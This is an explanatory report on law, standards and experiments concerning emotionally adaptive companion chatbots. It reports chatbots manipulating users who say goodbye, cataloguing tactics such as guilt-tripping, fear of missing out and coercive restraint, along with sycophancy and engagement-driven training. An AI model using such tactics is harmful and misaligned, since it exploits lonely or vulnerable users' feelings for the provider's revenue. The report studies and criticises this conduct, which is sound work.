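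Under all three texts, disloyalty can be hard to prove because it depends on what a company is trying to achieve. The evidence for that is mostly inside the company, in its training rewards, product targets and experiments. A regulator who sees only the chat can show that the bot sent pleading messages, but may struggle to show that the company knowingly profited from them.

### American consumer protection law

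The United States has no federal duty of loyalty for chatbots, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

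A chatbot's statement "I'll be lonely without you" could count as deceptive if the user stays because they believe it. The company would reply that everyone knows a chatbot doesn't get lonely, though some Replika users have felt that their companion had needs they had to meet. Unfairness would be harder to prove. The company could say that users can avoid the injury by closing the app, and the FTC would have to show that this isn't realistic for people who have become dependent. The FTC would also have to weigh the comfort other users get from the product against the injury.

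In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. It also asked how they limit harm to children and teenagers, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study, so it wasn't accusing any of them of breaking the law. Nearly a year later, according to Just Security, the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or an enforcement action.

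State laws on companion chatbots mostly deal with suicide, self-harm, sexual content and the protection of minors. Just Security finds no American statute that protects adults from chatbots designed to make them dependent. It argues for a federal one but does not recommend copying China.

Such a law would face a constitutional challenge because it would restrict what a company's product may say. Balkin proposed fiduciary duties partly for this reason. He argued that the First Amendment still lets the law regulate how doctors and lawyers speak to the people who depend on them, and that the same reasoning could cover online companies. That argument became harder to make in 2018, when the Supreme Court declined in *NIFLA v. Becerra* to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. A rule requiring the app to close when the user asks would probably be easier to defend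 in court than a rule about what the chatbot may say before closing.

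## Design guidelines for developers

Laws against manipulation forbid certain tactics, but developers still have to decide what a chatbot should write when a user says good night, how long to keep notes on the user's mood, and which metrics the product team should try to raise. Engineers, AI companies and psychologists have published advice on such decisions. They mostly agree that a chatbot should say that it is a machine, shouldn't exploit feelings to increase use, and should direct people in danger to human help. They disagree about how much it should remember, how human it should seem, and whether it may ever tell a comforting lie.

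### The IEEE standards

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has published two documents on "emulated empathy", its term for a machine's imitation of understanding and responding to feelings. IEEE (2024) describes the earlier one, IEEE 7014-2024, as guidance on developing, deploying and retiring systems that imitate aspects of human empathy. The IEEE P7014 Working Group wrote it to help designers promote human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. But Bakir and McStay, who worked on the later document, say that IEEE 7014 mainly concerns biometric signals, such as those used by software that labels facial expressions. A team whose chatbot reads typed words will therefore find less guidance in it, as in the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition.

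The later document, IEEE 7014.1-2026, covers general-purpose AI products marketed as companions, personal AIs, co-pilots, agents or assistants. IEEE approved it in February 2026 and published it in June (IEEE, 2026). It is a "recommended practice", which in IEEE's usage gives advice using the word "should", whereas a full standard sets requirements using "shall".

Bakir and McStay explain the central distinction in 7014.1, between weak and strong empathy. A system has weak empathy if it can sense or profile someone's state and respond to it. Strong empathy adds fellow feeling and a sense of responsibility for the other person. Emulated empathy uses weak empathy to give the appearance of strong empathy. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* quotes the document's term for the main harm, the "blurring of strong and weak empathy", which leads users to believe that an AI partner understands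 emotion as a person does.

In the bedtime example, "I'll be lonely without you" presents the machine as having a feeling and a need. Even "I'm sorry it was such a rough day" could suggest that the machine feels sympathy, though most people would take it as politeness. A cautious designer could write "That sounds like a rough day. Sleep well", which is nearly as warm and makes no claim about the machine.

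Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarizes the 29 recommendations in 7014.1. The lab is McStay's own research group, and he chaired the working group of about 70 people that wrote 7014.1. Under the recommendations, developers should avoid manipulation, sycophancy and "engagement tricks", and design for well-being instead of time spent in the app. They should protect children and vulnerable users through the design itself, which suggests that a warning label isn't enough. They should also treat emotional and biometric signals as intimate data and avoid overstating what the system understands. Other recommendations cover emotional dependence, mental health crises and the provider's fiduciary responsibility, and there is also guidance on "ghostbots", which imitate dead people. According to the University of Winchester's *Alex helps design ethical standards to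 protect public*, one contributor wants a waiting period after a death before anyone can use a ghostbot.

A team told to "design for well-being" knows which of two goals to train for, but not how to measure it. IEEE addressed measurement in an older recommended practice, 7010-2020. In *IEEE 7010*, Schiff and Ayesh (2020) present the practice as guidance on building well-being measures into every stage of an AI product's life.

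### Guidelines tied to a vendor

The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* sort products by use. The Initiative supports some uses if developers manage the risks, and lists others that it will never support. It asks developers whose idea isn't on its supported list to get in touch. An ethics committee developed six principles, including beneficence (doing good), scientific legitimacy, transparency and consent.

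The guidelines apply to technology "explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion", such as a voice assistant built to adjust to a caller's frustration. They may not cover a language model that was not designed to plead with lonely users but learned to do so because it kept them talking.

Hume AI sells models that interpret language and nonverbal expression, and its *Use case guidelines* require every commercial application that uses its models to follow the Initiative's rules. Those rules permit the technology with conditions, which is unsurprising because the company benefits if the rules make emotion-reading products look respectable. The requirement also gives the rules some force, because a developer who ignores them may be in breach of contract with Hume AI, whereas ignoring IEEE's advice breaks no agreement.

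Although Hume AI sells this technology, its technical advice cautions against treating an expression as a direct reading of how someone feels. Barrett and colleagues' review of facial expressions contains a similar warning. Developers should learn which signals matter in their own setting and test the product in each population that will use it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

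OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This would rule out training a model to plead with tired users to keep talking, but OpenAI itself decides which time counts as beneficial.

The commitment is also hard to check because it concerns what OpenAI intends when it trains a model. The Model Spec describes only the model, while the product also includes features such as memory. Even if a chatbot politely says good night, the app could send a notification ten minutes later.

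Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, which mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and illegality. They can override the defaults, which include avoiding sycophancy, so a company that builds a companion on an OpenAI model may be able to ask for more flattery than ChatGPT gives.

OpenAI has a more specific policy on "emotional reliance", which Search Engine Journal describes as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Under the policy, ChatGPT should encourage users who show these signs to contact other people and seek professional help. OpenAI changed its default model in October 2025 and reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its aims. Those percentages don't show how many such replies remained.

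*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It allows reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is.

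Claude may appeal to emotions only in ways that are "accurate and relevant", and may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. This is close to Noggle's view that emotions should suit the facts. "You said you have an early start" meets this standard, but "I'll be lonely without you" very probably doesn't, because nobody has good grounds for thinking it is true.

Askell and colleagues also forbid white lies. If a user gave a poor presentation and Claude believed their boss would remember it, Claude couldn't tell them that bosses forget these things all the time. Their own example is a person whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't say that nothing could have been done, but it could point out that hindsight gives a clarity they didn't have at the time.

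Companies that build products on Claude may give it a persona with its own name and personality. They may not instruct it to claim to be human when someone sincerely asks, or to use deceptive tactics that could harm users. Role-play is a harder case. The honesty rules don't apply to statements that both sides know to be a performance, so if an adult asked Claude to play a sulking character, Claude wouldn't be lying when the character complained of loneliness. Whether Claude should play the part would depend on whether doing so was likely to harm the user.

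The two companies also disagree about method. OpenAI relies heavily on explicit rules, while Askell and colleagues mostly prefer good judgement. They worry that a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could teach Claude to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs, but they accept that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. Outsiders can check some of this. For example, *SpecEval* (2025) graded 16 models against three published specifications.

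### Advice from psychologists

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) goes further than the AI companies to make chatbots less absorbing. It asks developers to add nudges to take breaks, reduce features that make a chatbot seem human, and limit its memory "to prevent the illusion of a continuous relationship". It says a chatbot should never persuade users away from real-life conversations. It also calls for psychologists to be involved throughout development and for independent audits before any model meant for wellness or mental health support goes on sale.

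It also explains why a soothing reply can be wrong. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may seek reassurance compulsively, and a chatbot that provides it can reinforce the compulsion. The first time such a user asks whether they locked the door, "I'm sure you did" seems kind. By the twentieth time, the same reply is reinforcing the compulsion, although the user's mood may look the same to the system each time. A chatbot that responds only to mood will miss this pattern, and one with no memory of yesterday's questions may miss it too. The advice to limit memory therefore has a drawback, and the association itself lists understanding a user's history among the abilities that mental health care requires.

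In its advisory, the association cites studies that link chatbots designed for wellness with less self-reported loneliness, depression and anxiety, but says that research on general-purpose chatbots doesn't support strong conclusions. It lists possible signs of over-reliance, such as hiding one's use or preferring the chatbot to people, and asks researchers to find out which signals show that an attachment has become unhealthy.

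*Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) objects to the assumption that closeness with a chatbot is fake. It argues that terms like "pseudo-intimacy" have led to ethical frameworks that give too little weight to the intimacy people can have with these systems. If a relationship with an AI companion matters to someone, wiping the companion's memory to protect them could hurt them. This is a good reason to warn users before such changes and to let them keep what they value, but it doesn't justify exploiting their attachment.

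### A design for one app

This example describes a hypothetical app for adults who want to talk at the end of the day, by text or voice. It runs on another company's language model, charges a monthly subscription and carries no adverts. Its makers could build it as follows, using the guidelines where the guidelines agree with one another. The numbers are invented.

**Signals.** The app responds to the meaning of what users say. It uses pitch and pace only with their permission, and it never uses cameras or heart rate. Bakir and McStay note that systems increasingly analyze voice and words together, so each affects how the system interprets the other. When a user turns voice analysis off, the app should therefore transcribe the speech and pass only the transcript to the model. If someone says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, the app asks how they are instead of acting on a guess.

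**Adaptation.** The app may adjust its tone, the length of its replies and the number of questions it asks. It doesn't copy the user's way of speaking, because doing so can create what Mitch Prinstein, the American Psychological Association's chief of psychology, calls "false intimacy" in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. The user's mood may change how the app words an opinion, but not the opinion itself. A weak business plan should get the same assessment whether its author seems cheerful or miserable, though the app might mention the plan's strengths first if the author seems miserable. Prices, offers and renewal requests never depend on mood.

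**Distress.** When the app detects possible danger, it stops role-play, jokes, flattery and all sales messages. It doesn't agree with hopeless or delusional statements. It asks directly whether the user is safe and links to a service staffed by people, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. In the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, Erickson-Schroth says a chatbot's role here is to connect the person with another human being, not to replace that connection.

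**Ending.** When the user says good night, the app sends one short reply with no question in it, then stays silent until a time the user chose. A button that closes the conversation is always visible. This rule can conflict with the one on distress, because a user in danger may say good night too. In that case, the app may ask one question about safety and show the crisis link, but it may not mention feelings of its own or disable the close button. A growth team could be tempted to treat every sad goodbye as an emergency, so someone outside that team should count how often the app uses this exception.

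**Storage.** The app remembers facts that the user asks it to keep, such as a sister's name, and shows them in a list that the user can edit. It deletes its estimates of the user's mood when the chat ends. It keeps notes on acute danger for 30 days, separately from other data, and only the safety system and its reviewers can read them. The company doesn't sell any of this data or use it for marketing.

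A company needs to know how many people renew their subscriptions, but it should not set targets for minutes, messages or return visits for the people who tune the app's replies, or use any of these as a training reward. The product team should instead track how often the app pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, how often users later regret the time they spent, and whether they got what they came for. Its surveys should include people who cancelled, since surveying only current users would miss many unhappy ones.

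**Review.** A psychologist and a safety reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on growth must both approve any change to the instructions, training rewards, memory or notifications. They repeat their checks whenever the supplier updates the underlying model, because an update can change the app's behaviour even if the company changes nothing. They also read a random sample of conversations, as the American Psychological Association recommends. The sample has to be large to catch rare faults. If the app pleads with one in every thousand users who say good night to stay, a reviewer who reads 300 goodbyes has a 74% chance of seeing no pleas (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Reading 3,000 cuts that chance to about 5%.

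Several of these choices go beyond anything the guidelines agree on:

| Question | What the guidelines offer | The app's choice |
|---|---|---|
| How much should it remember? | The American Psychological Association would limit memory; OpenAI carries some safety notes between chats | Facts the user selects, plus temporary safety notes |
| May it seem to care? | Emotional AI Lab says AI performs care but doesn't feel it; Askell and colleagues want "genuine care" from Claude and are unsure whether it is conscious | Warm wording, but no claims to feelings or needs |
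| May it tell a comforting lie? | Bakir and McStay accept some deception; Askell and colleagues rule out white lies | No, but it may choose what to emphasise |
| When should it suggest professional help? | OpenAI's models do so when they detect emotional reliance; Askell and colleagues oppose an automatic rule for emotional topics | When it detects danger or the user asks |
| When is use excessive? | No agreed number of hours or messages | The user sets a limit |
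| How long may it keep emotional data? | No agreed period | Until the chat ends, or 30 days for safety notes |

The choice on care would disappoint some users. An adult who wants a companion that claims to miss them would have to use another app.

### What voluntary standards can achieve

The Emotional AI Lab says courts could use 7014.1 as evidence of what reasonable design looks like. This claim comes from the standard's own makers, and courts have had little chance to test it because the document is so new, but it is plausible. In an American negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and a published standard can help show what careful companies do. If a chatbot begged a suicidal user to stay up talking and never mentioned a crisis line, the family's lawyer could point out that experts had advised against this in a free document.

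A developer that follows a standard could still be held liable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs at the time didn't carry them. A whole industry can be careless, so a company that makes AI companions couldn't escape liability merely by showing that its competitors' chatbots also plead with users.

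Public promises create another legal risk. If a company says it follows 7014.1 but secretly trains its chatbot to maximise the time users spend with it, American regulators could call the statement deceptive. Vague promises carry less of this risk. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target and says it is not a claim about how its models behave today. That is honest, but it would make such a case harder to bring.

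Large customers can give voluntary advice more force by writing it into contracts. A hospital that buys a chatbot for its patients could require the supplier to end conversations on request, delete mood estimates and pass an outside audit, and could cancel the contract if the supplier didn't comply. The hospital would have to rewrite each "should" as a requirement that someone can test. This does little for people who download a companion app on their own, because they can't negotiate the terms.

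Industry bodies can also put pressure on developers. The Privacy + Security Forum's *AI Companion Tech Governance* (2026) reports that BBB National Programs, which runs American self-regulation schemes, has taken up the safety of chatbots for young audiences. Under its advertising scheme, BBB National Programs can refer uncooperative companies to the Federal Trade Commission.

These guidelines don't change what a company can earn by ignoring them. The campaign group Public Citizen argues in *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) that companion businesses put profits ahead of safety. This can happen even when a company isn't callous. If guilt trips raised renewals by 5%, for example, a company that gave them up would lose that income, while its competitors could keep using them. The companies with the most to gain from manipulation are the least likely to adopt a standard against it.

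*Emulated Empathy* (McStay, 2025) accepts that voluntary standards aren't enough and argues for combining them with regulation. A law could set the duty, and a standard could supply details that legislators can't easily write or update. The AI Act already allows this for high-risk systems. It presumes that companies following officially recognised European standards comply with the requirements those standards cover. IEEE's two documents don't have that status.

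## The case for light regulation of emotional adaptation

People adjust to one another's feelings all the time. A teacher slows down when a pupil looks lost, and a nurse speaks more gently to a frightened patient. Supporters of light regulation think a chatbot that does the same is usually just communicating well. They would leave emotion inference legal by default, rely mainly on existing law against deception and defective products, and add narrow rules for specific dangerous situations, such as when a user is thinking about suicide.

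On this view, the warm reply in the bedtime example is the normal case, and the plea to stay is a fault in some products. A broad rule against the plea could remove the warm reply too. Companies risk fines for messages that regulators consider manipulative, but not for dropping kind ones, so a cautious legal department would prefer "Okay. Good night." Users would be unlikely to complain because they wouldn't know they had lost the kinder reply.

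How much this matters depends on how much good the kinder replies do.

### A chatbot built for therapy

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot designed by researchers at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot or join a waiting list. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder.

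Therabot asked users how they were feeling, and users could also start conversations themselves. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%.

These percentages compare Therabot users with where they started, not with people on the waiting list. Some users would have got better anyway, since people often seek help when they feel at their worst. Therabot users did improve more than the waiting-list group, so the chatbot was better than no treatment. But the trial had no version of Therabot without emotional adaptation, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from that adaptation and how much from the therapy techniques.

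The Therabot trial also provides little evidence about companion apps. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that existing companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated" for treating clinical symptoms. Psychologists and psychiatrists advised on Therabot throughout its development, which began in 2019. Even so, Heinz says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no generative AI is ready to work in mental health without supervision. The trial is still a good reason to let clinical tools respond to emotions under professional oversight.

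### Companions and loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested companions more directly. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of an assigned activity. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 who talked to an AI companion and, similarly, from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who chatted with another participant. Watching YouTube made no clear difference, and sitting alone made people lonelier.

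The human partner was a stranger in a text chat, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. The researchers also excluded about half the people they recruited, mostly for failing a confusing question about the instructions, though the results were similar with those people included.

A larger experiment comes closer to testing whether the warmth itself helps. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,381 people each talk for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots, all running GPT-4 but with different instructions.

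| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change | How far users felt heard (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion, caring and friendly | 36.3 | 27.5 | −8.7 | 70.6 |
| Assistant, helpful but unemotional | 35.8 | 33.7 | −2.1 | 24.9 |
| Limited bot for arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar | 36.6 | 37.1 | +0.5 | 11.5 |

The companion reduced loneliness about four times as much as the assistant. This is good evidence that a caring style helps, although the two chatbots differed in other ways. The companion had a human name, Jessie, while the assistant wrote formally and concisely and labelled every message as AI-generated. A chattier assistant might have reduced loneliness more without showing any sympathy.

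The effect was also small by psychologists' usual standards. They often divide a change by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary, and here that gives about 0.30 (8.7 ÷ 29).

In a third experiment, 314 people talked to the companion every day for a week, and another 362 only reported how lonely they felt. The companion's users were about six points less lonely after a session than before it. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week in both groups, so the chatbot seems to have provided repeated short-term relief but no lasting improvement. A week is too short to rule out emotional dependence, which longer trials have examined.

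### What young people say

Far more people seek comfort from general-purpose chatbots than from therapy chatbots like Therabot. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Among those who had, 25% found the advice very helpful and another 66.7% somewhat helpful.

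For many people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, the alternative may be no help at all. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* notes that 40% of adolescents with a recent major depressive episode received no mental health care. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said it had helped prevent their suicide. Such reports can't prove that Replika saved lives, but lawmakers should take them seriously before restricting it.

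The helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence than they look. They come from fewer than 200 young people and measure what users thought of the advice, not whether it was sound. McBain and colleagues warn that the ratings may partly reflect sycophancy, since a chatbot that flattered everyone could score well. Nearly two-thirds of the users had told nobody they asked a chatbot for this kind of advice, so a parent or doctor would have had little chance to correct bad advice.

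### Vague words and lost tools

The think tank ITIF argues that lawmakers are trying to ban things they can't define. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), it criticises a New York proposal, S9051, that would have restricted outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy". "Please" and "thank you" might seem polite to one user and sycophantic to another. ITIF also argues for leaving sycophancy alone because research shows that people prefer sycophantic models, even when the advice is bad. But if people prefer these models, they are unlikely to protect themselves by switching to a more honest chatbot.

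The objection about vagueness is stronger. A regulator could test whether a chatbot praises a business plan more highly when its author sounds miserable, but would struggle to decide whether the chatbot had given too many compliments.

In *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, ITIF made a similar complaint about the duty of loyalty in a North Carolina bill. It argued that courts had not defined the duty, so companies afraid of being sued might make companions harder for everyone to use. A statute could reduce this risk by listing examples of disloyal conduct, such as obstructing a user who wants to leave.

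The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, opposed S9051 as it stood in May 2026, before legislators amended it. The bill restricted "unsafe" chatbot features for minors. In *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), the council says these included first-person pronouns, so a shopping assistant couldn't have told a teenager, "I found three options for you." A limit on unprompted questions about emotions would have stopped a mental health tool from asking, "How are you feeling?" The bill also limited a chatbot's memory to 12 hours and had no exemption for educational tools.

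Some of these examples are persuasive. A tutor that can't ask a struggling student how they feel is a worse tutor, and banning the word "I" would do little to stop manipulation. Others seem strained. The Business Council says the rule on emotional questions would cover "How can I help you today?", but few people would call that a question about feelings.

The Business Council also warns of conflicting obligations, because New York already had a law on AI companions, in force for only about six months. ITIF counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots nationwide, but the laws passed so far conflict less than that number suggests. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, count 11 states with such laws by June 2026 and call them "broadly similar".

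ITIF would rather have parental controls, referrals to crisis services and standards for chatbots that offer professional services. It praises a Utah law that requires licensed therapists to help develop mental health chatbots. It also wants separate rules for companions and general assistants, so that a law about emotional attachment doesn't also cover a shop's customer service chatbot.

Even ITIF considers some emotional tactics harmful. Its example is a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a child doesn't log in every day, and it suggests that parents should be able to turn such features off. Parental controls might protect a ten-year-old with attentive parents, but they don't protect a lonely adult.

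### The free speech objection

Under the US First Amendment, the government generally can't restrict speech because of its content unless the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that forbade a chatbot from saying "I'll be lonely without you" would target particular words, so it would probably have to pass that test if a chatbot's output is protected speech. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) notes that many state bills on children's online safety have failed First Amendment challenges.

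A chatbot has no free speech rights, so a free speech objection to regulation relies on the company's right to speak or the user's right to listen. The company's claim is weaker if nobody there chose the chatbot's words or knew the model would write them, but the user's claim doesn't depend on who wrote them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, and held that the Constitution protects games even though players help shape the story. An adult who wants an AI companion that sulks could make a similar argument.

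The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from the privacy group EPIC, treats chatbots as products and so would hold their makers responsible for unsafe designs. This approach works well for notifications, default settings and training rewards, but it is harder to apply when the alleged defect is a sentence the chatbot wrote.

Courts have only partly addressed whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following a long relationship with one of its chatbots. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled on an early motion in the case. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed,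 but she also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech.

The family settled in January 2026, so the case won't produce a final answer. Higher courts may soon have other chances to rule. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots.

The free speech objection is a better argument for narrow rules than for no rules. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a state could more easily ban a chatbot from falsely claiming to have feelings while selling a subscription than from being too affectionate.

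### The end of custom personas in China

China's rules on AI companions show how a broad rule can affect people who value these systems. Around the time the rules took effect in July 2026, three big Chinese AI apps removed their tools for creating custom characters. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June, and Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao followed in July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March, according to Just Security, though only some of them had custom characters.

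According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), Qwen's users were to lose their earlier conversations, while Doubao's could still view theirs until 15 October. Some users had modelled characters on relatives who had died. Others used characters for language learning and writing, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026).

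Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a 24-year-old student, Li, who had talked for about two years to a Doubao character based on a video game. She said he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt, and losing him felt like a breakup. She had also come to spend more than five hours a day with him. Another user, Chen, exchanged over 35,000 messages with an AI copy of her ex-boyfriend. It let her say things she had bottled up, but it became an addiction and made it harder to move on. Regulators could cite both cases to defend the rule, and critics could cite them to show what users lost because of it.

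The ban on inducing emotional dependence didn't explicitly require the closures. Companions for adults remain legal, and ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns. Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that Doubao attributed the change to "product adjustment". An analyst they interviewed suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on features with limited commercial prospects.

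Still, the timing suggests the rule was a major reason. The companies probably found it safer to remove the characters than to work out when a friendly one starts to induce dependence. Supporters of light regulation expect companies to respond to vague rules this way. The closures may not have reduced dependence much, since smaller apps kept running and Chen paid to create another copy of her ex on a different platform.

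Some of the damage came from how suddenly the companies acted. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that she prefers better regulation of platforms to outright bans. She wants platforms to let users save their memories and move their characters elsewhere when a service closes.

### Whether the benefits need engagement tactics

Critics of light regulation can accept all the evidence that companion chatbots help people and still want to ban them from guilt-tripping users who say goodnight. In the loneliness experiments, people felt better after talking to a chatbot instructed to be caring and friendly. The published design included no instruction to make users feel guilty about leaving. A ban on guilt trips would therefore leave the helpful part of the companion intact.

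In the later experiments, the companion used one mild engagement tactic. If a user was silent for two minutes, it sent a message such as "Are you still there?" People who sent more messages during the week-long study also had slightly larger drops in loneliness, about 0.8 points for every ten extra messages. The extra messages may not have caused the extra relief, because people who were enjoying the conversation probably wrote more, so this result is a weak reason for a company to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without the check-in, or test one that pleaded with people to stay.

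The evidence of benefit is therefore a strong argument against banning emotion inference or sympathetic replies, but a weak one against banning particular tactics. Supporters of light regulation could accept a ban on particular tactics if it were worded clearly enough that companies didn't also remove sympathetic replies.

### Who writes the exemptions

Companies have also tried to shape the laws that would apply to them. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in March 2026 and found them very similar. Except for Georgia's, the bills exempted chatbots that were part of another service, which could have excluded products from Google and Meta. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue.

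Google publicly supported three of the bills, and one of its representatives proposed changes to Hawaii's at a hearing. That doesn't prove Google wrote the bills. An official at the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted. By September, NPR reported that some states had enacted laws, drafted with heavy industry input, that exempted most of the most popular chatbots.

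Lawmakers can make a law more practical by consulting companies. Sean Camacho, a sponsor of Colorado's bill, told The Colorado Sun that lawmakers had worked with tech companies on rules they could reasonably implement. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, died by suicide after using Character.AI's chatbots, opposed the bill. The Miami Herald reports that she objected to a standard that required only "technically feasible" protections because she thought it gave companies too much say over what was feasible.

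Lobbying doesn't make the arguments for light regulation wrong, and there are good reasons to exempt a chatbot that only tracks parcels. It would make more sense to base the exemption on what a chatbot does than on where it is housed, which has little to do with risk. A companion inside a messaging app can plead with a lonely user just as well as one in its own app. A shopping assistant could be exempt while it helps people shop, and lose the exemption if it starts telling them that it misses them.

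## What experiments show about emotional tactics, engagement and dependence

Whether a chatbot's pleas to stay need a separate rule depends partly on whether they work, and on how talking to such a chatbot for weeks affects people. Researchers have tested both in experiments. A single well-timed message can get people to reply when they were about to leave. It is much less clear that warm or clingy chatbots make the average user lonelier, and the most worrying figures about heavy users are correlations.

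### When users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, a situation very close to the bedtime example. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share passed half among some of the longest conversations. So the most involved users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives an app the chance to stop them.

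The team then collected 1,200 replies to farewells from six popular apps, 200 from each. The paper calls these "real farewells", but GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- **Premature exit** suggests that the user is leaving too soon (34% of the manipulative replies).
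- **Emotional neglect** implies that leaving hurts the chatbot (21%).
- **Emotional pressure to respond** pushes the user to answer questions (20%).
- **Fear of missing out** hints at something the user will get by staying (16%).
- **Physical or coercive restraint** describes the chatbot holding on to the user or refusing to let them go (13%).
- **Ignoring the goodbye** means carrying on as if the user hadn't said it (3%).

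"Already? I'll be lonely without you", from the bedtime example, combines premature exit with emotional neglect.

The apps differed widely. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, never used any. One app is weak evidence that a company's purpose makes the difference, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without these tactics. Chai's low figure is surprising because its developers had described rewarding an earlier chatbot for keeping users engaged. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training, developers' instructions or some other source.

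An early version of the paper put the overall share of manipulative replies at 43%. The latest version puts it at 37.4%, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. With Flourish included, the share is 31%. The revised paper doesn't explain the drop from 43%, and its closing discussion still says "nearly half", which is apparently left over from the early version. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) uses the lower figure.

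Any such percentage depends on what counts as manipulation. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without trying to manipulate anyone. The two coders' almost perfect agreement shows only that they applied their categories in the same way.

### What a plea achieves

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The experimenters then told them the required time was over and had them send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could close the chat at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

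In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same tactics or a neutral reply. They rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app and how much the company deserved to be sued, each from 0 to 100.

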